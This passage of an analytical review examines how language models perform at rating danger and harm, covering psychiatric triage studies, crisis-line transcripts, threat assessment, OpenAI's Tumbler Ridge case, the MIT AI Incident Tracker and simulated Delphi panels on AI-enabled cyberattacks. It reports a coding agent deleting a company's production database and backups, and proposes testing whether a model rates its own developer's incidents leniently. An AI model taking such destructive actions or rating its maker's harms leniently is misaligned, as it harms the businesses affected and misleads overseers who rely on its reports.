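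The rater reads a message or a whole conversation and decides whether the danger is absent, possible, serious or imminent. Each level calls for someone to act. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale whose lowest level calls for self-care or a routine appointment and whose highest calls for immediate medical assessment. The law can also impose duties. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) defines a very-high-risk statement as one that legally obliges a US therapist to pause therapy until they have assessed whether to report the client or intervene, for example through hospitalisation.

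These scales combine severity, likelihood and timing. "Imminent" refers to when the harm may happen, and someone can be in grave danger over the coming year without being in danger tonight.

### Fifteen chatbots and 112 psychiatric cases

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 chatbots, all but one released between March 2025 and March 2026, on 112 invented cases, 28 for each of the four levels. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and a psychiatrist checked them. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each case into a message of about 560 words, written as if by the patient or someone close to them, that included every fact needed to choose a level. The chatbots received the definitions of the levels and picked one for each message.

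| Correct level | Assessment needed | Rated correctly (%) | Rated too urgent (%) | Rated not urgent enough (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | None beyond self-care or routine review | 46.2 | 53.8 | Not possible |
| Intermediate | Within a week | 19.6 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Urgent | Within 24 to 48 hours | 52.4 | 47.6 | 0 |
| Emergency | Immediately | 94.4 | Not possible | 5.5 |

The chatbots missed the emergency in 23 of 415 ratings (5.5%), each time rating it one level too low. In these misses, they often recognised that the patient was deteriorating badly but reasoned that there was no active suicidal intent or current violence. The 415 ratings cover only 28 cases, so the miss rate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.8% to 15.9%. Fifty clinicians also rated the cases. When at least three-quarters of them called a case an emergency, the chatbots missed it in 8.1% of ratings.

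Of the 786 wrong ratings, 763 were too urgent, which errs on the side of caution but can send people to emergency care unnecessarily. The signed error was +0.47 levels. Some of these errors may be fair differences of opinion, since two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63.1% of the time and agreed less on the two middle levels than on the extremes. But even when the clinicians agreed, the chatbots were least accurate on intermediate cases.

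Most of the errors seem to come from where each chatbot set the cutoffs between levels. The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order but differed in how alarming a case had to be before they moved it up a level. Those that missed fewer emergencies also tended to overrate more cases. Adjusting each chatbot's levels by a fixed rule improved accuracy without increasing the number of missed emergencies, although the researchers tested this only on reworded versions of the same cases.

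The chatbots' stated confidence did not help identify errors. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 missed emergencies. Their ratings were also very consistent over three runs, with an intraclass correlation of 0.971, so repeating the question would seldom have exposed a missed emergency.

Products built on such models can have miss rates well above 5%. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a test of ChatGPT Health on 60 medical cases written by clinicians. The product underrated 51.6% of emergencies on a nearly identical scale. Those cases were mostly not psychiatric, and a consumer product adds its own instructions and filters to the underlying model. Either difference might explain the higher rate, but nobody has separated their effects.

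### Transcripts from a crisis line

Real conversations are longer than messages written for a test, and they may leave out relevant facts. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used 100 transcripts from krisenchat, a German text line for young people, all from female users aged 14 or over. Four counsellors from its suicide prevention unit checked each transcript for 16 risk factors. Five of the factors, including a suicide plan and previous attempts, count for three points each, and the other 11 count for one point each. A total of 12 or more means very high risk. The researchers chose 25 transcripts for each of four risk levels.

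Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, answered the same 16 questions thirty times for every combination of prompt and temperature, and the majority answer counted. At temperature zero, with a prompt containing only the question, the model was perfectly consistent about which transcripts were very high risk, but it recognised only 6% of those the experts had rated that way. With examples added to the prompt, it recognised 31% and wrongly rated 8% of the other transcripts very high risk. Because the experts had rated only 25 transcripts very high risk, the 31% could plausibly be anything from 9% to 53%.

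For the bare prompt, the paper also reports an agreement coefficient of 0.75 between the model and the experts at the very-high level, after a statistical correction. That figure is misleading on its own, because the model missed 94% of the most serious cases.

The checklist probably made the misses worse. A risk factor that the model overlooks counts as absent, so each oversight lowers the total. With the bare prompt, the model found only 4% of the suicide plans, each worth three points. Missing information has the opposite effect in CVSS, where filling gaps with the most common values pushes a flaw towards Critical. The model also never saw a whole transcript. A typical very-high-risk user had sent 370 messages, but for each question a search program gave the model only the five passages that seemed most relevant, so some evidence may never have reached it.

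Mixtral sometimes erred even when it had the evidence. In one answer, it wrote that the patient had confirmed a plan for suicide, then concluded that she had expressed no current suicidal ideation. Mixtral is far weaker than the chatbots Weilnhammer and colleagues tested, so its miss rate is a poor guide to current models. A stronger model would presumably miss less, but anything it missed would still lower the score.

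### Do models agree with clinicians as well as clinicians do?

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o matched clinicians' consensus on the severity of risks more often than two clinicians matched each other. Six clinicians rated 151 transcripts of chatbots talking to simulated patients, with at least three clinicians per transcript. GPT-4o then rated the severity of four risks in each transcript: suicide, self-harm, substance misuse and domestic violence. It matched the consensus 82.5% of the time, compared with 75.3% between two clinicians. For suicide, the figures were 77.5% and 65.7%.

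The comparison favours the model, because a consensus is easier to match than a single clinician. Vowels and colleagues also used the same 151 transcripts to calibrate the judge and to validate it. Exact agreement doesn't show whether the remaining 17.5% of ratings were too high or too low, which is especially important here.

The classification test by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues is fairer because it compares each model with one expert at a time. Four experts and three models sorted 206 users' messages into six kinds of crisis, such as suicidal ideation or violent thoughts, or "no crisis". GPT-4o mini did best, with an average kappa of 0.645 against individual experts, compared with an average of 0.553 between experts. The kappas are unweighted because the categories have no order.

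Identifying the type of crisis in a message is a different task from rating its severity, but the most common disagreement was about whether there was a crisis at all. When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. The model and the experts disagreed in this way slightly less often. Risky behaviour, such as dangerous driving, was harder for the model. When either the model or an expert saw it, the other saw no crisis in 52% of cases, compared with 36% between two experts.

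The reference rating can also come from the person who was in danger. For *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (2026), Vowels, Vohra and colleagues built cases from the past experiences of 180 people and asked each of them how severe the risk had been. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet agreed substantially with these ratings, though less well on suicide and self-harm than on partner violence or substance misuse. This reference has weaknesses too, because people may remember a crisis differently from how it seemed at the time.

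### Scoring the reply instead of the message

In a second test, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had models score chatbots' replies to messages of this kind from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). These scores rate the quality of the reply, not the danger the user was in. GPT-4o mini's result was 0.645 in both tests, but in the first it is a kappa, where higher is better, and in the second it is a mean absolute error, where lower is better.

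When rating replies, the two human raters agreed with each other more closely than the models agreed with the human score. The human raters came within one point of each other for 95.3% of replies, with a mean difference of 0.46, while GPT-4o mini came within one point of the human score for 84.2%. The researchers also averaged the scores of three models. The average had a mean error of 0.670, slightly worse than GPT-4o mini alone, and came within one point of the human score for only 76.8% of replies, less often than any of the three models alone. The researchers suspect that averaging pulled the scores towards the middle of the scale. For example, if one model gives a reply a 1 and the other two give it a 4, the average is 3, which hides the low score.

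*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared model judges with clinicians in rating how chatbots handled simulated users at risk of suicide. In 61 of 1,350 pairs of ratings (4.5%), the judge passed conduct that a clinician considered potentially harmful, and in 53 pairs (3.9%) it did the reverse. The judges missed more than 4.5% of the conduct that clinicians considered potentially harmful, because the 1,350 pairs include many in which the clinician saw no potential harm.

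### Threats against other people

There is much less evidence on violence. In *Ep 59. Can AI and LLMs like ChatGPT assess school shooting threats?*, Riedman summarises his dissertation, in which he had six models rate six invented scenarios based on real threats to American schools. In an earlier study, 245 police officers had rated the same scenarios. The models' average severity ratings were within one point of the officers', with no statistically significant difference, and the models' ratings varied less.

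Riedman concludes that a model could be the sole assessor in schools that lack trained experts. Six scenarios are too few to support that conclusion, because such a small test can easily miss a real difference. Low variation is an advantage only if the ratings are right, and an average of 245 opinions isn't necessarily right. In another study that Riedman co-wrote, it was difficult in 40% of cases to tell whether a school shooting threat was real or a joke, according to K-12 Dive.

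Professional threat assessors often use checklists. *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment* (Acklin, Topping and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on the TRAP-18, a checklist for lone-actor terrorism. It lists eight warning behaviours, such as telling a third party about an intended attack, and ten background characteristics. Two trained assessors and the model each used it to code the same anonymised real case. The assessors took about three hours each, and the model took less than two minutes.

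The model and both assessors agreed on every warning behaviour. On the background characteristics, the two assessors had a kappa of 0.58 with each other, and the model's kappas with them ranged from 0.23 to 0.62. The researchers suspected that a double negative had confused the model on one item, so they reworded it. The model then got that item right but changed its answers on two others, and it now coded a history of criminal violence as present, though both assessors had coded it as absent. The model ran at temperature zero throughout. The study covers a single case, and one of its authors owns the checklist.

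*Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (Farber, 2025) compared AI models' and human experts' risk assessments of invented offenders. The models gave higher risk scores and agreed with each other more than the experts did. They also gave more weight to an offender's history, while the experts paid more attention to recent improvement. This was a pilot study, and because the offenders were invented, there were no reoffending outcomes to show whose assessments were right.

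### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate rater will raise mostly false alarms if real threats are rare. Suppose that 1 message in 10,000 is a real threat, and that a rater catches 95% of real threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. In a million messages, it would catch 95 of the 100 real threats and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages. Only about 1 in 106 flagged messages would be a real threat.

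In general, if *p* is the share of real threats, *s* the share of them that the rater catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are real is:

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Catching more threats hardly changes the share of flags that are real. Even if the rater caught all 100 threats, only 1 in 101 of its flags would be real. Cutting false alarms raises that share much more, but for half the flags to be real, the rater could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless messages.

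Published accuracy figures can mislead because the share of a model's flags that are correct depends on how common very high-risk cases are. Thomas and colleagues deliberately made a quarter of their transcripts very high risk. At that proportion, a model that recognises 31% of such cases and wrongly flags 8% of the others is right in 56% of its flags. If only 1% of conversations were very high risk, about one in 27 of its flags would be correct, even with the same 31% and 8% rates.

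American schools also receive far more threats than they have shootings. Riedman estimates that they receive about 100,000 threats a year, and Education Next (2023) reports 145 school shootings in the 2020–21 school year. Even if a separate threat had preceded every shooting, only about 1 threat in 700 would have led to one. Many threats that are never carried out still deserve a response, because the person who made them may need help or may have frightened a whole school.

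A second review makes it much more likely that a flagged message is a real threat. If a second rater with the same error rates checked the 10,094 flags, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first rater's, about 90 real threats and 100 false alarms would remain. Nearly half of the final flags would be real, but the two reviews together would miss 10 threats in every 100 instead of 5. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because both raters read the same ambiguous words and so their mistakes would be related.

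### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attack

OpenAI uses a second review of this kind. In an August 2025 blog post, quoted in TGRT Haber's *ChatGPT ile konuşanlar dikkat! 'Bazı' konuşmalarınızı polise bildirdiğini itiraf etti*, the company said it sends conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others to a small team trained in its usage policies. The team can ban accounts, and OpenAI may contact the police if reviewers find a threat of serious physical harm to others. At that time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. Whether OpenAI referred a case to the police could therefore depend on whom the user might hurt as well as how serious the danger was.

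A case from Canada shows how much the threshold for alerting the authorities matters. In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection flagged an account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees examined the messages. Some wanted to inform the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the case met the standard for doing so. The company's leadership decided not to inform them.

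OpenAI's stated standard was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company said it had found no credible or imminent planning, and it banned the account. On 10 February 2026, eight people died in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and police identified the account's 18-year-old owner as the suspect. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

The automated system flagged the right account eight months before the attack, but the people who reviewed it disagreed about how much danger justified calling the police. A standard that requires imminent danger will exclude an attack that is months away, even if the threat is credible. Dropping that requirement would lead to police calls about more cases like this one, but also about many people who would never hurt anyone. OpenAI says it weighs the possibility of violence against privacy and the distress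 a police visit can cause. The attack doesn't prove that the reviewers misread the evidence in June, because attacks sometimes happen even when the risk was correctly rated as small.

Whether the standard decided the case is now in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies. If the claim is true, a more accurate risk rating might have made no difference. British Columbia is also suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

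## Harm from AI incidents, rated for a public database

Rating harm that has already happened should be easier than judging whether a message will lead to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, grew by 148 incidents between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the reports on each incident, classify it and rate how severe each kind of harm was. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. MIT also notes that the 2026 World Disasters Report and Time magazine have used its results.

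### From news reports to a score

In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), Mylius describes a tool he built, which at the time sent two requests per incident to Claude Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. In the first, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms and classified the incident by type of risk and cause. In the second, it rated the severity of the listed harms without seeing the original articles, because commentary in them had contributed to misclassifications. This separation could also help with bug bounty reports, where the reporter's alarming claims may push a model's score up. The model also wrote a short justification for each decision so that people could trace its mistakes.

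Incident 3 in the database, for example, harmed aircraft passengers and crew in 2018, according to the part of its June 2026 record printed in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026). In a pipeline like the one Mylius describes, the first request would turn the news reports into a summary and a list of harms, including physical harm to these people, and assign a risk domain, in this case "AI system safety, failures, & limitations". The second request would compare the listed harms with the severity scale. The incident is rated 4 out of 5 for direct physical harm and 1 for direct harm from malicious content. It has 30 ratings because the tracker rates each of ten kinds of harm in three ways: as a direct result of the incident, as an indirect result, and as inferred by the model from the description.

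The ten kinds of harm come from the framework in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), which left severity to a later version. Mylius added a severity scale from 0 to 10, and AI Incident Tracker (2025) announced a switch to a scale from 1 to 5, with all incidents rated again. MIT FutureTech, the research group Mylius works with, used the following definitions in a survey of experts. These definitions draw on his work, but the tracker's wording may differ.

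| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
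| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

By these definitions, the 4 for incident 3 means at least 100 casualties, but half a million deaths would also get a 4. The financial column has no level for a loss of $50 billion. Giudici and colleagues count ten incidents rated 5 for direct financial loss. If the tracker uses the same limits, each cost at least $100 billion. A stock market crash might cost that much, but ten losses of that size seem like a lot, and someone should check them by hand.

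Mylius doesn't claim that a level means the same thing in every category, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative charts incidents by their highest rating in any category. On that chart, a leak of two million people's data would rank the same as the aircraft incident under the definitions above.

A database entry can also cover many events. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to search the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. The search found 12 matching entries for 2025, which were estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of these must come from three entries that each summarise many cases, such as one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A severity rating for such an entry depends on whether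 the rater considers one victim or all of them.

Most of the tracker's ratings are 1. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents in the June data have that rating, so a rater that always answered 1 would match the tracker 78% of the time. For direct environmental damage, only one incident has a rating above 1, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*.

### Ten incidents, two reviewers and eight models

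Until June 2026, the evidence on the tracker's accuracy came from spot checks. Mylius estimated from these that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, on the 0-to-10 scale then in use. The differences were more common for qualitative harms than for countable ones. Hoffmann and Frase had expected people to disagree more about harms that nobody can observe directly. A third party can verify a broken arm more easily than the harm a violent video did to a child who watched it.

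MIT then ran a pilot study of eight models on 10 incidents, one from each of the tracker's seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports and rated each incident separately, using the same instructions as the models and no outside information. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final ratings, which the study used as the reference for the models' ratings. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 (which the tracker was using), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2.

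Each model made five classifications with the original prompt.

| Classification | Ratings by each rater | Models compared with the human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity, ten kinds of harm | 100 | Several at or above it; Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 furthest above |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Far below it for several models |
| Cause, three questions | 30 | All eight above it |
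| Risk domain, seven options | 10 | Most close to it, Gemini 3 Flash Preview clearly above |
| Risk subdomain, 24 options | 10 | Some below it, by about one incident |

The reviewers' weighted kappa with each other was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the EU AI Act risk level, which can be unacceptable, high, limited or minimal. On risk level, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B all agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. Across all the models and prompts that MIT tried, the rating was too high in 43% of the risk-level errors and too low in 57%. MIT gives no such split for harm severity, so the study doesn't show whether the tracker makes AI incidents look more or less serious than they are.

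Over the three runs on each incident, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer most often, averaging 94% across the five classifications, and Haiku 4.5 least often, at 69%. Yet Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that agreed best with the reviewers on harm severity, so choosing a model for consistency alone would have excluded it.

To improve the EU AI Act ratings, MIT had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where they disagreed with the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. MIT tested each one alone and then all five together. Opus 4.6 with all five clarifications did best overall and reached the human baseline on every classification. MIT concludes that models have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline" and that using them is a viable way to expand the tracker.

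### How much the baseline proves

A baseline of 0.31 is easy to beat, but its meaning is unclear. The reviewers may have seriously disagreed about how bad the harms were, or there may have been few ratings above 1. Two reviewers can agree on 92 of 100 ratings and still have a kappa of only 0.29, if they agree on a 1 for 90 of them and a 2 for two, and split between 1 and 2 on the other eight, four in each direction. If the reviewers seriously disagreed, a model that matches the baseline is about as unreliable as they are. If ratings above 1 were rare, the model may be doing well, but the test contains too few serious harms to show whether it can recognise them.

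The 100 severity ratings also carry less information than 100 independent ratings would, because they come from 10 incidents. A reviewer who misunderstands one report may get several of its ten ratings wrong.

As in *K-Bench*, the comparison also favours the models, because MIT compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with the reviewers' consensus. The size of this advantage can be estimated if the consensus behaves like the average of the two reviewers, all errors are independent, and all raters have the same average rating. Let *T* be the variance in true severity, σ² the variance of each reviewer's errors and *m*² the variance of the model's errors. For a large sample, the weighted kappas are then:

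$$\kappa_{\text{reviewers}} = \frac{T}{T+\sigma^2}, \qquad \kappa_{\text{model}} = \frac{2T}{2T + m^2 + \sigma^2/2}$$

If the reviewers' kappa is 0.31, a model exactly as error-prone as one reviewer would score about 0.37 against their consensus. Its score would fall to 0.31 only if its error variance were 50% larger than a reviewer's. A model can therefore match the human baseline and still be a worse rater than either human. The comparison can also underrate the model. If both reviewers misread a report in the same way, their agreement goes up, and a model that read it correctly scores lower. Comparing the model with each reviewer separately, as Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues did with crisis messages, would remove the advantage of the consensus, and MIT already has the ratings to do it.

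Another problem is that MIT revised the prompt and tested it on the same 10 incidents. Opus 4.6 wrote its clarifications after reading the cases that the models got wrong, so they may fit those cases and do little for others. Picking the best of several prompts also inflates the result. If all seven versions, including the original, led a model to the right level for 60% of incidents in the long run, and their errors were independent, the best of the seven would on average get about 8 out of 10 right. In practice, one model's errors under similar prompts are related, so the gain from luck would be smaller, but it wouldn't disappear.

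One result in the pilot may be due to this kind of luck. Opus 4.6 scored slightly below the human baseline on risk subdomains with the original prompt and reached it with the revised prompt. The clarifications were about the EU AI Act, so the improvement most likely came from a chance change in how the model classified one incident.

Only the EU AI Act result depends on the revised prompt. Several models had already reached the baseline for harm severity with the original prompt, so the weak points in the severity result are the baseline and the consensus.

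MIT acknowledges most of these limits. It treats differences of one or two incidents as noise on the classifications with only 10 ratings, and it based its choice of model on patterns across all five classifications. It plans a study with more incidents and suggests using more reviewers for each one. MIT also plans to set aside a group of human-reviewed incidents to check later performance, because the revised prompt came from the test incidents. It will then classify the whole database again with the new model and prompt. This should prevent a false trend that could appear if different models rated the old and new incidents.

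The tracker's website is less consistent. One page says that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that an article will follow. *How is AI harming us?* still says that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. The website also mentions 13 categories of harm, while the pilot tested ten.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to code 9,001 incidents by type of risk, who suffered the harm, where it arose and which organisation was involved. On 100 incidents, Claude's kappa with a human coder was 0.92. This suggests that models can sort incidents reliably, but neither coder rated severity. The study also had only one human coder, so there was no measure of agreement between people to compare with Claude's score.

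### When the report names the rater's developer

Some incidents in the database involve the companies that make the raters. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counts 28 incidents with Google as the deployer and 20 with OpenAI. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that misinterpreted a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. Opus 4.6 was also one of MIT's two strongest candidates to take over the tracker, and if it does, it could end up rating harm it caused.

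Nobody appears to have published a check for whether models rate their own developer's incidents leniently. MIT's pilot doesn't compare errors by developer, and its 10 incidents would be too few to do so. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to suspect leniency, because it reports that models associate their own company and its chief executive with good words more than they do a competitor's. But associating a name with good words is very different from underrating a data loss. The better-known family bias, in which judges overrate the output of related models, may not apply either, because journalists, not the models themselves, usually write incident reports.

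A direct check would be to give Claude the same report twice, changing only the developer's name. In the PocketOS report, a rival's model and company would replace "Claude Opus 4.6" and "Anthropic", and a third version could use an invented company. Any other clues to the developer would also have to change. If Claude rated the financial loss a 2 under Anthropic's name and a 3 under the rival's, something about the name would have changed the score. OECD's summary gives no figure for the loss, so the rater has to use some judgment.

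That difference alone wouldn't prove that Claude favours its own developer, because Anthropic might have a better reputation in the text that all models learn from. Models from other developers should therefore rate the same versions. If they also gave a 2 and a 3, reputation would be the likely cause, but if they gave a 3 both times, Claude's lower rating would look like self-interest or loyalty. The same design would also detect a model that rates its developer's rivals too harshly. For a tracker that has used Claude, that bias matters more if the database contains far more incidents from other companies than from Anthropic.

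The check doesn't require experts, because it compares a model's ratings with each other, not with a right answer. But it has to use incidents with some serious harm, because most of the tracker's scores are already 1, the lowest rating, and leniency can't lower them. It also has to cover the whole pipeline. If the second request includes only a list of harms, testing that request alone would miss leniency in the first, where a model could leave a harm off the list or classify the cause as human error.

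About 120 incidents, a manageable number, would give an 80% chance of detecting leniency in one model. This assumes that leniency lowers one rating in ten by one level, and that 6% of ratings also move by one level between runs for no reason, in line with Opus 4.6's average self-consistency. Comparing that model with other developers' models would take more incidents. Recent or invented incidents would work best, since a model might recognise a famous case even with the names changed, as models seemed to recognise software flaws by their CVE numbers.

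Swapping company names would not reveal leniency in the instructions, because they apply equally to every company. Opus 4.6 proposed the clarifications that MIT adopted for its best-performing setup, and a model could in principle define "high risk" so narrowly that fewer AI products qualify. There is no sign that Opus 4.6 did this, and MIT limited the danger by testing the model's proposals against human ratings, though only on those 10 incidents. The clarifications may also have helped Opus 4.6 more than the other models because it wrote them. MIT could test both possibilities by having a person or another developer's model write a rival set and running both sets on new incidents. The signed error for each set would then show whether Opus 4.6's wording lowers the risk levels.

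## Panels of simulated experts estimating AI-enabled cyberattacks

MIT's tracker covers incidents that have already happened. Governments and AI companies also want to know how much more damage criminals would do with a better AI model, which no database records. In fields such as nuclear safety, the usual approach to such questions is to ask a panel of experts. Researchers have begun to replace the experts with a language model that plays each of them in turn. The risk scores from these panels cover both likelihood and severity, because the end result is an expected loss in dollars per year.

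### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, developed at the American research institute RAND in the 1950s, combines experts' judgements in rounds. Every expert gets the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then circulates a summary of the spread of estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without names. The experts revise their estimates, sometimes more than once, and the facilitator combines the final numbers, for example by averaging them. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) write in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study usually takes three to four months.

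In their own version, a language model serves as both the experts and the facilitator. A program sends the briefing to the model five times, each time with a different persona, a short description of an invented expert. For cyberattacks, the five are a defender who watches company networks, an analyst who takes malware apart, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. For each persona, the model returns a number, a plausible range and an explanation. As facilitator, it then writes the anonymous summary, which the program sends back to all five personas for revision. The final estimate is the mean, or the median where a few very large values would dominate the mean. Repeating a human study of ransomware this way with GPT-5.1 cost about $11 and took 11 minutes.

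### A ransomware model with ten estimates

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk as the product of how often someone starts an attack, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm follows. Their organisation, SaferAI, applied this to nine kinds of cyberattack in a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). One of the nine is a ransomware attack in which a gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company, steals and encrypts its data and demands money. The expected yearly loss is:

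$$\text{Loss} = \text{gangs} \times \text{attempts per gang} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

The gang has to get through every step of the attack, such as breaking in and moving from one computer to the next, so its chance of success is itself a product of the chances at each step. The panel estimated the chances for six of these steps, as well as the number of gangs, the attempts per gang, the ransom and the victim's recovery costs, for a total of ten factors.

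The researchers first set a value for each factor in a world without useful AI, based mostly on past attacks. The panel then estimated how the factor would change if the gangs had an AI that could solve a given test task. The tasks came from two benchmarks, Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. With five difficulty levels per factor, each expert had to make 50 estimates.

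Of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached, nine did this for the ransomware attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the simulated panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five personas in a single round, because a second round had not noticeably improved its estimates in early trials. This meant the simulated experts never saw each other's arguments, although doing so is central to the Delphi method. They were the only panel for the other eight kinds of attack, but one human expert checked their numbers for implausible values.

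On the ransomware attack, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower than the humans'. When Murray and colleagues combined all the factors, the humans' estimate of the rise in total risk was much larger than the simulated experts', by more than tenfold at the extreme.

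### Where the tenfold gap comes from

When a model multiplies its factors, it multiplies their errors too. If factor *i* is wrong by a share *e*ᵢ, the total is wrong by this ratio:

$$\frac{\text{estimated total}}{\text{true total}} = \prod_i (1 + e_i)$$

If each of the six factors is 10% too low, their product is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, of the correct value, which is 47% too low. If three are 10% too high and three are 10% too low, the errors largely cancel and the product is only 3% too low. The main risk is therefore that a rater will err in the same direction on every factor. This seems likely here, since anyone who thinks AI is overrated will probably give low estimates throughout.

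By the same arithmetic, if all six probabilities were 15% below the human estimates, the largest difference found, the total would be lower by a factor of 2.7. At the average difference of 6%, the factor would be at most 1.4. (This treats the percentages as shares of the human estimate. If they are percentage points, the effect could be larger for unlikely steps, because a fall from 30% to 15% halves the result.) Differences in the quantities could lower the total much more. Two quantities at 70% below the human estimates would lower it elevenfold, and three at 54% below would lower it tenfold. Most of the gap must therefore come from the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage, together with how the method handles uncertainty.

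That last part is easy to overlook. Each expert gives a range as well as a best guess, and for quantities the method uses this average:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\text{lower bound} + 4 \times \text{best guess} + \text{upper bound}}{6}$$

Suppose a human and a simulated expert both give 30 gangs as the most likely number. The human gives a range of 10 to 170, with a mean of 50, and the simulated expert gives a range of 20 to 40, with a mean of 30. If three independent quantities differed in this way and were multiplied together, the human's total would be 4.6 times higher, even though the two had identical best guesses. Murray and colleagues found differences of this kind. The human experts became much more uncertain about extreme outcomes as the hypothetical AI improved, and the simulated experts did not.

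Narrow ranges can even make a threat seem to shrink. The simulated experts' figures implied that the best AI of late 2025 would reduce the expected damage from espionage by a leading state and from ransomware against large companies. This was partly because they thought AI tools would cause friction for skilled attackers, but also because they had replaced the wide, lopsided ranges of the no-AI estimates with narrow, symmetrical ones. In the example above, a rater who kept 30 as the most likely value but narrowed the range would report a 40% fall.

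A few human experts with very high estimates may also have widened the gap. The reported rise in risk is the mean of all the experts' estimates, and in the human panel this mean lay above the middle half of the distribution. If eight experts expected AI to double the risk and one expected a hundredfold increase, the mean would be an almost thirteenfold increase, but the median would still be a doubling. Comparing medians, as in the study of supplier questionnaires, would help to check this.

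Lorenz and Fritz ran the same ten estimates with two other models and got errors in both directions, so we can't conclude that language models in general underrate this threat. The table gives the median estimates for an AI that can solve the hardest benchmark task. The last row is the product of the first two.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
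| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

GPT-5.1's total is 30% lower than the humans' and Opus 4.1's is 13 times higher. The same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a crowded criminal market, appear in both models' written reasons, so those reasons don't explain the difference. It comes from their very different estimates of how far AI could overcome the obstacles. A reader who checked only whether the reasoning was sensible would have accepted either total.

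### The ransom question

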